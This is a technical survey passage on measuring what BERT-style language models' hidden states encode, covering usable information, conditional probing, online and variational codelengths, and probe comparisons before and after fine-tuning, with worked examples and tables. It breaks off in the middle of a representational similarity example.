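The theorem and the tests cover only decoder-only models such as GPT-2, which read from left to right, not encoders such as BERT. Later work on the subject, including *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), has the same restriction. The result probably extends to BERT, though these papers don't prove it. The main steps of the proof don't seem to depend on left-to-right reading, since BERT's components are smooth in the same sense and any of its tokens can attend to the position where two sentences differ.

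The proofs also treat hidden states as real numbers with unlimited precision, while computers round them. A BERT-base hidden state has 768 numbers of 32 bits each, or 24,576 bits. The longest input BERT accepts, 512 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000, takes about 7,600 bits to specify. A single hidden state therefore has enough bits to identify the whole input, although this doesn't show that BERT's hidden states actually do so.

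Recovering the input from hidden states can take a lot of work even when it is possible. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt one position at a time. At each position, it runs the model on candidate tokens until it finds the one whose hidden state matches. Using gradients to guide the search, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error, in an average of 28 seconds each. The algorithm needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position. It also relies on left-to-right processing, so it can't be applied directly to BERT, where the first token's hidden state already depends on the last token. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the problem as having one correct answer that is hard to compute efficiently.

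Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". This is correct for the models in their theorem if "information" means mutual information. But an engineer who wants to put a linear task head on a fine-tuned encoder can't run a vocabulary search for every word.

Some hidden states keep information that a task doesn't need in a form that is easy to decode. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models whether an image contained a particular object. Linear probes on the models' hidden states could identify the colours and materials of other objects in the image with near-perfect accuracy. Those models have to handle many kinds of question, so the result doesn't show how much unneeded information a BERT model fine-tuned for one task would keep.

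### Usable information

Mutual information is also hard to estimate. If a hidden state identifies its sentence, it must contain at least as much information about a word's tag as a static embedding of the word. Yet in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, the estimate for BERT was lower than the one for fastText, a set of static embeddings, in six of eleven languages, including Turkish, where the difference was 0.13 bits. The probes had limited training data and could not extract all the information present. The paper ends by recommending that researchers study how easy information is to extract.

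Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already proposed a measure that builds in such limits. Its user first chooses a family of predictors, written V, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty about a label Y is then the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach from X:

H_V(Y | X) = inf over *f* in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

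Here f[x](y) is the probability that predictor *f* gives to the correct label y when its input is x. "Inf" means the lowest value that the family can reach or get arbitrarily close to. Usable information, or V-information, is the resulting reduction in uncertainty:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The symbol ∅ means no input, in which case the best prediction is usually the frequency of each label. The family V must include predictors that ignore their input, so that usable information is never negative. A linear probe ignores its input when all its weights are zero. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

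An ordinary probing experiment estimates this quantity if the experimenter reports cross-entropy instead of accuracy. Training searches the family for a good predictor, the test loss estimates H_V(Y | X), and subtracting that loss from the entropy of the labels gives the usable information. Most software calculates the loss with natural logarithms, so the experimenter has to divide by 0.693 to get bits. Xu and colleagues also prove limits on the estimation error, which are tighter for simpler families.

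Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. An opponent with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so it has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text. A language classifier can predict almost nothing from the encrypted version, but a lot from the plain text. Decryption makes the information usable for that classifier without adding mutual information. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation. The two papers agree that the inequality holds for mutual information but not for usable information.

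### An example with two bits

Let a and b be two independent fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1. The label is a XOR b, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 otherwise. Before seeing a or b, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the label.

Suppose a hidden state is a pair of numbers (a, b). A linear probe computes a score w₁a + w₂b + c, and a higher score means a higher probability for label 1.

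| a | b | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | c |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + c |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + c |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + c |

The two scores for label 0 add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, as do the two for label 1. The average score is therefore the same for both labels, whatever the weights. Because cross-entropy is a convex function of the score, the probe does best by giving each label a probability of 50% in every case. Its loss is then 1 bit, the same as without any input, so the usable information is 0.

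Accuracy may not reflect this. With w₁ = w₂ = 1 and c = −0.5, the probe classifies three of the four cases correctly. But its error on the fourth raises the cross-entropy more than the three correct predictions lower it, so its loss is above 1 bit.

Now suppose the next layer computes (a, a XOR b). The second number is the label itself, so a linear probe can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero by increasing the weight on that number. The usable information is therefore 1 bit. The layer does not change the mutual information, because applying XOR to its two numbers gives back b.

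| Hidden state | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| (a, a XOR b) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| a only | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The hidden layer needs only two units, since ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) equals the label in all four cases.

Fine-tuning could change a hidden state from (a, a XOR b) to (a, b), or it could remove everything but a. A linear probe for a XOR b would drop from 1 bit to 0 in both cases. A larger probe would stay at 1 bit in the first case and drop to 0 in the second, so running both probes distinguishes the two cases. With real hidden states, a drop on both probes is less conclusive, because the information may have moved into a form that even the larger probe can't extract.

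### Conditional probing

Researchers often interpret a probe's result by subtracting the result for a baseline such as the word embeddings. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that this can be misleading. For example, a layer might encode part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "love". Most words are unambiguous, so a probe on this layer does worse than one on the word embeddings. The subtraction then gives a negative result, even though the layer contains exactly the information that the embeddings lack.

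Their method gives the baseline to both probes. For each word, the experimenter:

1. chooses a baseline vector B, for instance the word's vector at layer 0;
2. trains a probe on B joined to a vector of zeros, which keeps the input the same size;
3. trains a second probe of the same type on B joined to the hidden state from the layer under study;
4. subtracts the second probe's cross-entropy on test data from the first probe's.

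The result estimates the conditional usable information, where R is the hidden state:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

Suppose the baseline alone leaves 0.40 bits of uncertainty about the tag, the layer alone leaves 1.20, and the two together leave 0.10. Subtracting the layer's uncertainty from the baseline's gives 0.40 − 1.20 = −0.80 bits. Conditional probing gives 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 bits, which is the information the layer adds to the baseline.

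This step would make no difference if the measure were mutual information, because a reversible hidden state already identifies the word. It matters for usable information because a linear probe may be unable to extract the word's identity from a high layer.

Hewitt and colleagues tested conditional probing with linear probes on ELMo and on RoBERTa, a model with BERT's architecture and a revised training procedure. Simple subtraction gave ELMo's two layers 0.20 and 0.16 bits of information about part of speech beyond the embeddings. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, halving the difference between the layers. In RoBERTa, simple subtraction showed part-of-speech information declining in the later layers, but conditional probing showed that the information not available from the embeddings persisted much deeper into the network. The decline was mainly in information that the embeddings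 already supplied. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the pattern across layers.

A conditional result can't be larger than the uncertainty that the baseline leaves. The English results in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* show how small that uncertainty can be. They come from separate probes on fastText and BERT, not from joined vectors, but the same limit applies.

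| Property | Entropy | Left by word embeddings | Left by BERT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Dependency label | 4.48 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The word embeddings leave only 0.39 bits of uncertainty about part of speech, so even a layer that contained a perfect copy of every tag could add no more than that. BERT's gain of 0.16 bits is 4% of the total entropy, but 41% of what the embeddings left. If a baseline left only 0.02 bits, every layer would score close to zero, however clearly it encoded the property. A study should therefore report both the conditional result and the uncertainty left by the baseline. A comparison of BERT before and after fine-tuning should also use the same baseline vectors for both, because fine-tuning can change the word embeddings.

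A high conditional probing result also needs careful interpretation. In the XOR example, let b be the baseline and a the hidden state. A probe with a hidden layer gains a full bit of information about the label when it has both a and b, but none from either alone. Conditional probing therefore attributes the full bit to the hidden state, even though the hidden state is uninformative about the label without the baseline.

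### The choice of predictors

Usable information is undefined until someone chooses the family V, and different choices can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a probe has to predict a XOR b. One model's hidden state is (a, b), and another's is a copy of a XOR b that is wrong 11% of the time. A linear probe gets 0 bits from the first model and 0.5 from the second, while a probe with a hidden layer gets 1 bit from the first and 0.5 from the second. If the choice of V is arbitrary, the ranking of the models is too. Sutter and colleagues say that the debate over how complex a probe should be "was never solved by the probing literature".

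Hewitt and colleagues reply that choosing a probe family V amounts to a hypothesis about how the model encodes a property. Using linear probes, for example, tests whether a linear map can extract parts of speech. Xu and colleagues likewise see their measure's explicit assumptions as an advantage. On this view, the question "How much does this layer contain about syntax?" is incomplete until V is specified.

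Allowing a probe to be any function is no more neutral than restricting it. Sutter and colleagues studied a related method that looks for a map between a network's hidden states and the variables of a chosen algorithm. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. In their experiments, flexible non-linear maps achieved a perfect match even on language models with random weights. As one of the models was trained, simpler maps began to work too. The complexity of the map needed therefore helped distinguish a trained model from an untrained one, while a match with an unrestricted map did not.

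In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose a principle for choosing V, which is that the probe should have the same form as the part of the model that would use the information. They built a probe shaped like one of BERT's attention heads and trained it to predict parse trees. At layer 7 of multilingual BERT, it extracted 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits about the tree of an average English sentence. A more restricted version, which treats each pair of words symmetrically as Hewitt and Manning's structural probe does, extracted only about 23 bits. The five-bit difference comes entirely from the probe. The result shows how much an attention head could extract, but BERT's own pre-trained heads did not produce attention patterns that closely resembled parse trees.

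An engineer can often choose a probe based on the intended use, such as a linear probe for a linear task head. This reasoning is weaker when a researcher wants to say what BERT "knows" about grammar, because no particular use then favours one family of probes. The claim should therefore name the probes that support it.

Even when the family V is well chosen, usable information depends only on the best predictor in V, not on how many labelled examples it takes to find that predictor. Two encoders can have the same usable information even if finding the best predictor takes 500 labelled sentences for one and 50,000 for the other. Codelength, which Voita and Titov (2020) introduced to probing in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, also reflects how much labelled data is needed.

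## Measuring how easily a property is decoded

Voita and Titov's description-length probing measures, in bits, both how hard the probe is to learn and how much error remains after training. If the probes on two encoders end up equally accurate, the encoder whose probe needed fewer labels scores better.

### The sender and the receiver

Voita and Titov explain the measure through two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the hidden states for a corpus, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible.

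If a label has K possible values and Alice uses no other knowledge, she needs log₂ K bits to encode each label, or n log₂ K bits for n labels. This is called the uniform code. With 45 part-of-speech tags, it uses 5.49 bits per word.

If Alice and Bob share a trained probe, she can use short codes for the labels to which the probe gives a high probability. A label with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A correct tag with a probability of 0.99 costs about 0.01 bits, and one with a probability of 0.001 costs 10. All n labels y together, given the hidden states h, cost

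−Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

This is the probe's average cross-entropy multiplied by n. Nobody actually transmits anything. The researcher only calculates how long the message would be.

However, Bob doesn't have the trained probe. A large enough probe could memorise all the labels and bring this sum close to zero, but then the labels would be stored in its weights. The message length must therefore also account for the probe, and Voita and Titov use two alternative methods to do this.

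### The variational code

Alice could send the probe's weights first and then the labels. A probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on ELMo's vectors of 1,024 numbers has about 2.07 million weights, which would take 66 million bits at 32 bits each. The uniform code for all 950,028 training labels in the Penn Treebank takes only 5.2 million bits, so Alice needs a way to describe the weights in fewer bits.

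Most weights don't have to be exact. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that a weight lies somewhere between −1 and 1, with all values equally likely. If the probe works equally well for any value within a range of width 1/8, Alice only has to tell Bob which of 16 such ranges to use, which takes 4 bits. If any value between −1 and 1 works, she doesn't have to send any bits for that weight.

The variational code applies this idea to all the weights θ at once. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution α, and training produces a new distribution β:

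L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_θ∼β Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | hᵢ)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far β has moved from α and gives the number of bits needed to encode the weights. The rest of the formula is the average number of bits needed to encode the labels when the weights are drawn from β. Training minimises the total, so it makes a weight more precise only if this saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the weights. Voita and Titov chose a prior that favours removing whole units, so their training also shrinks the probe.

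### The online code

With the online code, Alice never sends the weights. She and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its random seed, its training procedure and a series of block ends t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n. Then:

1. Alice sends the first t₁ labels with the uniform code.
2. She and Bob each train the probe on those labels, which gives them identical weights.
3. Alice encodes the next block of labels with this probe, and Bob decodes it.
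4. They train a new probe on all the labels sent so far, and repeat from step 3 until none are left.

The total length is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their hidden states)

where θᵢ are the weights after training on the first tᵢ labels, and i runs from 1 to S − 1. Each probe has to predict labels it hasn't yet seen, so memorising the earlier ones helps only if they are informative about the later ones.

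Take 1,000 labels with two classes and block ends at 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. Probes on encoders A and B have the following losses, in bits per label:

| Labels | Loss, A | Bits, A | Loss, B | Bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 (uniform code) | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.4 | 40 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.6 | 120 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.25 | 150 | 0.25 | 150 |
| Total | | 350 | | 460 |

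The final loss is the same, but B's code is 110 bits longer because its probe learned more slowly. Papers often report the compression ratio, which is the uniform codelength divided by the actual one. Here it is 1,000/350 = 2.9 for A and 1,000/460 = 2.2 for B.

A fully trained probe with a loss of 0.25 bits per label would encode all 1,000 labels in 250 bits. The remaining 100 bits for A and 210 for B are the extra bits used while the probe was still learning. Voita and Titov split their online codelengths in the same way, using the loss of a probe trained on all the data.

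Their first block ends at 0.1% of the data, and each later endpoint is roughly double the one before, up to 50% and then 100%. This requires ten probes, but most of them train on very little data, and together they use about as many training examples as one probe trained on the whole corpus. The online code also works with an ordinary probe, whereas the variational code needs special layers and, in their experiments, 200 passes over the data.

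### Real tags and random labels

Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo with the part-of-speech control task, which gives every word a fixed random tag. They used a probe with two hidden layers, a type that had learned random tags almost as well as real ones in Hewitt and Liang's experiments. Codelengths are in kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Labels | Accuracy | Online code | Variational code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
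| 0 | real | 93.7 | 173 | 163 |
| 0 | control | 96.3 | 302 | 267 |
| 1 | real | 97.5 | 96 | 85 |
| 1 | control | 91.9 | 515 | 470 |
| 2 | real | 97.3 | 115 | 103 |
| 2 | control | 89.4 | 717 | 612 |

At layer 1, accuracy on the control labels is less than six points below accuracy on the real tags, but the online code for the control labels is more than five times as long. At layer 0, accuracy is higher on the control labels, but their code is still much longer. The code is probably longer because the probe has to learn each word's control label separately. Real tags follow patterns, so a probe can often tag a new word correctly, although without context it will keep making mistakes on words such as "love".

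The variational code also showed how large a probe each task required. At layer 1, training reduced the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the control labels.

Voita and Titov then used Tenney and colleagues' edge-probing tasks to compare trained ELMo with a version that had random weights above its embedding layer. For constituent labels, the online code was 1,149 kilobits long with the embeddings, 1,081 with the random model's first layer and 570 with the trained model's first layer. Most of the reduction therefore came from training.

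For parts of speech, the same three codes took 462, 294 and 192 kilobits. The random layer accounts for 168 of the 270 kilobits saved, or 62%. Voita and Titov conclude that the random model gains less than half as much from context as the trained one, but they compare compression ratios (24.5, 38.5 and 58.8), by which the random layer's share of the gain is 41%. A paper that reports compression ratios should give the codelengths too.

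### How stable codelengths are

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech test with ten probes with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, eight of the ten were more accurate on the control labels than on the real tags, but the real tags had the shorter code with all ten. The ranking of the model's layers was also the same for every probe. For real tags, the online code took 87–96 kilobits at layer 1, 107–116 at layer 2 and 163–173 at layer 0.

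The ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy changed across five random seeds. Layer 1 had higher accuracy than layer 2 with one seed (97.48 against 97.31) and lower accuracy with another (97.38 against 97.48). The layers' codelengths remained clearly different across the seeds.

The codelengths for control labels were much less stable. At layer 1 they ranged from 477 to 790 kilobits, with the smallest probes at the high end. All ten probes had at least one hidden layer, so the experiment doesn't show whether linear probes would rank the layers the same way.

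The two codes usually give consistent results, but not always. For named entities, the online code is slightly shorter at layer 2 than at layer 1 (26 kilobits against 27), while the variational code is shorter at layer 1 (27 against 30). The best layer for classifying relations between words also differs between the two codes. Differences of a few percent are therefore too small to rank layers.

Codelength and accuracy sometimes lead to the same conclusion. In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) cite a study of RoBERTa models with different amounts of pre-training, in which ordinary edge probes and description-length probes showed the same trends. They therefore used ordinary probes to compare pruned versions of a model, all of which have hidden states with the same number of dimensions. This seems reasonable when the differences in accuracy are large,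 but riskier when they are less than a point.

### Setting a target loss

Codelength depends on the size of the dataset. Suppose the example above continues to 100,000 labels, with both probes staying at a loss of 0.25. A's code grows to 25,100 bits and B's to 25,210. The difference is still 110 bits, but the compression ratios are now almost equal, at 3.98 and 3.97.

The ranking can also change as the dataset grows. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, calculated online codelengths for ELMo on part-of-speech tagging. With 461 labels, layer 0 had the shortest code, 12% shorter than layer 1's. With 474,838 labels, layer 1's code was 43% shorter than layer 0's. The probe learned faster from the word embeddings in layer 0 but reached a lower loss with the contextual layers.

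Whitney and colleagues plot a probe's loss on new data against the number of labels it was trained on. A standard probing score is one point on this curve, and online codelength is approximately the area under it. Both require the researcher to choose a number of labels. Whitney and colleagues suggest choosing a target loss ε instead, and they define two measures. Sample complexity is the smallest number of labels with which the probe reaches the target:

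SC(ε) = min { n : L(n) ≤ ε }

L(n) is the expected loss after training on n labels. Surplus description length adds up the loss above the target:

SDL(ε) = Σₙ max(0, L(n) − ε)

In the example, with a target of 0.3 bits, A's sample complexity is at most 200 labels, and B's is between 200 and 400. With a target of 0.25, both are between 200 and 400, so the block ends are too coarse to show which encoder needs fewer labels. Their surplus description lengths do differ, at about 100 bits for A and 210 for B, and these figures stay the same if the dataset grows to 100,000 labels.

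With a target loss of 0.1, the probe on ELMo's layer 1 needed about 238,000 labels and the probe on layer 2 about 475,000. The probe on layer 0 never reached the target. With only 461 labels, no probe reached it, so both measures gave lower bounds rather than a premature ranking of the layers.

The target loss is hard to choose. If it is lower than any probe can reach, both measures are infinite. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw input and using its loss as the target. An engineer who already knows what loss or accuracy the product needs can set the target from that.

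Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, avoid choosing a target by subtracting the trained model's own test loss:

EDL = L_online − n × (final test loss)

They developed this measure to study how much a language model learns in fine-tuning, but the formula also works for a probe. If the final test loss is 0.25 in the example, excess description length is again 100 bits for A and 210 for B. However, a low value is ambiguous, because random labels also give a value near zero when the model never learns to predict them. Researchers should therefore report the value with the final loss.

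### Accuracy against probe complexity

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object that a description length depends on the prior over the probe's weights, so a researcher could choose a prior that shortens the description length for a favoured type of probe. This objection applies to the variational code but not to the online code, which, as they note, depends on the probe's predictions rather than its parameters and so can compare probes of different types.

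"Pareto Probing: Trading Off Accuracy for Complexity" proposes reporting a probe's accuracy and complexity separately. For each encoder, it trains many probes and plots each one's accuracy against its complexity. The probes that no other probe beats on both counts form a curve called the Pareto frontier. The area under this curve, up to a fixed complexity, summarises the encoder in one number.

For linear probes, they measured complexity by the rank of the weight matrix or by its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. For larger probes, they shuffled the training labels and measured how accurately the probe could memorise them. Unlike a control task, this method can give the same word several different labels, and it scores the probe on its own training data.

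When complexity was measured by the nuclear norm, vectors that only identified the word did better than multilingual BERT on part-of-speech tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, at every level of complexity. This seems to be because of the task. In English, a dictionary of each word's tags in the training data is enough to tag 86% of words correctly, so simple probes do best when the word is easy to identify. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use harder tasks, such as finding the whole parse tree. On that task in English, multilingual BERT had an area of 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText's static embeddings. In Marathi, though, fastText was slightly ahead (0.27 against 0.25).

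Unlike a single score, the frontier can show, for example, that one encoder is better for small probes and another for large ones. But its shape depends on the complexity measure, and there is no agreed way to choose the measure.

### The best probe for each encoder

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, argue that comparing two encoders doesn't require using the same probe for both. They give each encoder the probe that suits it best and choose that probe by its Bayesian evidence, the probability of the observed labels averaged over all possible weights:

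p(y | h, P) = ∫ p(y | h, θ) p(θ | P) dθ

P specifies the probe's architecture and its prior over weights. A probe that is too simple can't fit the labels, while one that is too flexible spreads its probability over many other labellings, which leaves less for the actual one.

The evidence is the probability of all the labels, which is the product of the probability of the first label, the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Its negative log₂ is therefore an online codelength with blocks of one label, in which Bayesian updating replaces ordinary training. The variational code gives an upper bound on this codelength.

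Immer and colleagues applied this method to 28 tasks, using linear probes and probes with one or two hidden layers. For tasks on words and word pairs, the method seldom selected a linear probe, except on random vectors. Linear probes could also overfit. On German part-of-speech tagging with BERT, the gap between training and test loss widened when the penalty on large weights was too weak.

BERT didn't always do better than fastText when each encoder was allowed its own probe. fastText did better on verb tense and on all the word-level tasks in Turkish, while multilingual BERT did better on dependency labels in every language. Immer and colleagues suggest that fastText suits Turkish because it builds a word's vector from parts of the word, and Turkish expresses much of its grammar through suffixes.

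When comparing two versions of BERT, choosing the best probe for each shows how easily the property can be decoded with any of the probes considered. But this might hide that the property has become harder to decode linearly, which matters if a product uses a linear task head. A fixed linear probe would show that loss.

The methods differ in what the researcher holds fixed:

| Method | Held fixed | Result |
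|---|---|---|
| Codelength | probe and number of labels | bits needed for the labels, including learning |
| Sample complexity | probe and target loss | number of labels needed |
| Surplus description length | probe and target loss | bits spent above the target |
| Pareto frontier | number of labels, set of probes and complexity measure | best accuracy at each complexity |
| Bayesian evidence | number of labels, set of probes and their priors | probability of the labels under the best probe |

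### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use the online code, often for subjects far from BERT and syntax. Astrach and Pinter (*Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models*, 2025) trained small transformers to inflect words in seven languages and probed them for features of speech sounds. Features that matter locally, such as the voicing of final consonants in Turkish, compressed well from the vectors of individual sounds. Vowel harmony, which makes the vowels across a word match, compressed better from the encoder's output.

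When Astrach and Pinter shuffled the labels, all the compression ratios fell below 1, which means the code was longer than the uniform one. This can happen when a probe fits accidental patterns in the early blocks and then makes confident wrong predictions on the next block. They also gave rare labels more weight in the loss. This helps with unbalanced classes, but if the weighted loss is also used to calculate the codelength, the total is no longer the number of bits Alice would need.

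Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, used the online code to evaluate explanations instead of hidden states. The explanations score how much each input word influenced a model's answer. A probe had to predict from the five highest scores whether the model had answered from the supplied text or from memory. They first trained the probe on 10% of the data, then updated it after every ten examples. They averaged the result over ten random orders of the data and reported bits per example.

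*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) also updates one probe continuously instead of training a new one for each block. It mixes older examples into each update to approximate training on all the earlier data. This saves time, but a probe that forgets earlier examples will produce a longer code even if the hidden states are equally good.

Papers also define compression in different ways. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) divides the online codelength by the uniform one, the inverse of Voita and Titov's ratio. With this definition, a lower score is better, and Encoder A in the example would score 0.35 instead of 2.9.

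### When two codelengths are comparable

A codelength depends on the hidden states, probe, training procedure and dataset. If the learning rate is too low for one encoder's probe, that encoder's codelength increases even though the information is just as easy to decode. To compare two encoders, the experimenter should use the same labelled words, block ends, probe architecture, optimiser and stopping rule, and rescale both sets of hidden states to the same range. If the best learning rate might differ between the encoders, the experimenter should run the same learning-rate search for each on development data.

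The order of the examples also affects the measurement. Donoway and colleagues recommend using the same order for both encoders or averaging over several orders. Doing both is better. For example, running the same five random orders on both encoders gives five paired differences, and their spread shows whether the average difference is larger than the noise.

If the encoders' hidden states have different sizes, the probes have different numbers of weights. The code length then measures how easily this type of probe decodes the property from each encoder at its own size, which may be what an engineer wants to know. But a longer code for the encoder with smaller hidden states may be due to that size difference alone.

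Codelengths in kilobits aren't comparable across properties, because the datasets differ in size and in number of labels. The compression ratio only partly corrects for this. If 90% of the labels are "no" and 10% are "yes", a code based on these frequencies alone takes 0.47 bits per label and has a compression ratio of 2.1, without using the hidden states. A ratio of 2.5 on such data is only a little better, so a study should also report the codelength from label frequencies alone.

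## Comparing BERT before and after fine-tuning

Two versions of BERT-base are easier to compare than two unrelated encoders, because their hidden states have the same size and they tokenize every sentence the same way. But two fine-tuning runs on the same data produce different models, so a change in a probe's score may come from the particular run rather than the task.

### Setting up the comparison

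To separate the two, the experimenter can:

1. fine-tune several copies of one pre-trained BERT, changing only the random seed, which sets the task head's initial weights and the order of the training data;
2. run the same labelled sentences through the original and every copy, and store the hidden states of all layers from 0 to 12;
3. train a new probe on each layer of each model, with the same settings throughout;
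4. subtract the original's score at each layer from each copy's score at that layer;
5. compare the average change with its spread across the copies, and with BERT's lead over a word-embedding baseline.

Step 3 needs new probes. A probe trained on the original model may fail on a fine-tuned copy only because the same information is now encoded in different directions.

Suppose three fine-tuned copies of BERT change a score by −0.4, −1.1 and +0.2 points. The average change is −0.43 with a standard error of 0.38, so the drop could easily be noise. Changes of −2.4, −3.1 and −1.8 have the same spread, but their average of −2.43 is more than six standard errors from zero. An experimenter who had fine-tuned only one copy and got the −1.1 might have reported a loss that the other two copies don't support.

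### Edge probes after MNLI, SQuAD and parsing

The best-known comparison is *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020), which fine-tuned BERT-base on three tasks. For MNLI, which has 433,000 sentence pairs, the model must decide whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. The task head uses only the CLS vector. For SQuAD, which has 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, the head picks the tokens where the answer starts and ends. For dependency parsing, the head predicts the whole parse tree.

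They then trained Tenney and colleagues' edge probes on each model. The table shows the original BERT's F1 and how many points the three fine-tuned models and two baselines differ from it. Semantic proto-roles are finer properties of an argument, such as whether a person pushing something is aware of doing so. Relations are links such as cause and effect.

| Property | BERT-base | MNLI | SQuAD | Parsing | Word embeddings | Random BERT |
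|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.53 | −0.17 | −1.52 | −0.22 | −8.99 | −13.61 |
| Constituents | 84.35 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 | −12.88 | −24.13 |
| Dependencies | 95.45 | −0.51 | −2.49 | +0.18 | −15.57 | −18.19 |
| Entity types | 96.19 | −0.34 | −0.96 | −0.62 | −6.56 | −9.97 |
| Semantic roles | 92.87 | −0.36 | −2.90 | −0.50 | −13.57 | −15.04 |
| Coreference | 95.72 | −0.49 | −0.84 | −1.22 | −5.82 | −6.15 |
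| Semantic proto-roles | 84.61 | −0.67 | −0.40 | −1.17 | −6.56 | −12.21 |
| Relations | 79.50 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −2.53 | −20.68 | −40.53 |

(The two-decimal figures come from the preprint by Merchant and colleagues, which swaps the two baselines for constituents. The table follows the order in the published version, where the random model scores lower, as it does on every other property.)

Scores varied by about 0.7 points when Merchant and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning, by 0.5 when they retrained only the probe, and by 1 point when they repeated the pre-training. Thirteen of the 24 changes are within 0.7 points. Even the largest loss, 2.90 points for semantic roles after SQuAD, is much smaller than the 13.57-point gap between BERT and its word embeddings. Merchant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning doesn't cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge when a model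 learns a new task.

The conclusion is fair, but the table also shows a small, fairly consistent loss. Of the 24 changes, 21 are negative. Noise alone would be unlikely to produce this, although the changes aren't independent, since all eight properties in a column share the same fine-tuned models. After fine-tuning on SQuAD, BERT also lost 21% of its lead over word embeddings on semantic roles and 17% on parts of speech.

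Fine-tuning on parsing raised the score for constituents and lowered the scores for relations, coreference and semantic proto-roles. Merchant and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning strengthens information that helps with the new task and may lose information that contributes less. Dependency labels are the property closest to parsing, yet their score rose by only 0.18 points, perhaps because it was already high at 95.45. However, description-length probes needed fewer examples to learn dependency labels after fine-tuning on parsing. These probes showed minimal change for most other combinations of task and property.

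### Which layers the edge probes used

Every edge probe in the table used the learned mix of all the layers, including the word embeddings. Merchant and colleagues chose this version to test whether the model as a whole retained the information. But if fine-tuning made parts of speech undecodable at layers 10 to 12, the probe could shift its weight to layer 6 and score almost as well as before. The table therefore can't rule out a large loss in the top layers.

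Their structural probes are more informative on this point because each used a single layer. After fine-tuning on MNLI and SQuAD, the correlation between predicted and true tree distances barely changed until the final layer, where it dropped slightly. Edge probes trained on the last layer alone gave similar results. Merchant and colleagues think the last layer is unlikely to keep all the linguistic information because it has to serve only the task head. After fine-tuning on parsing, the structural probes scored higher from about layer 5 upwards.

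The size of the drop depends on the metric. In the preprint, Merchant and colleagues also measured UUAS and how often the probes found the root of the sentence, and both fell more than the correlations did. A correlation stays high as long as the distances are in roughly the right order, but a small error in one distance can put a wrong link in the tree.

### Representational similarity analysis

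A probe can detect a change only in the property it was trained to predict. To measure the overall change, Merchant and colleagues used representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. RSA compares the vectors that two models produce at the same layer for the same tokens in the same sentences. For each model, the experimenter calculates the cosine similarity between the vectors of every pair of tokens. The RSA score is the Pearson correlation between the two models' lists of similarities. Merchant and colleagues used 5,000 tokens, so each list had about 12.5 million entries.

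With only three tokens, the lists are short enough to show:

| Pair | Original | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| cat–ran | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| dog–ran | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
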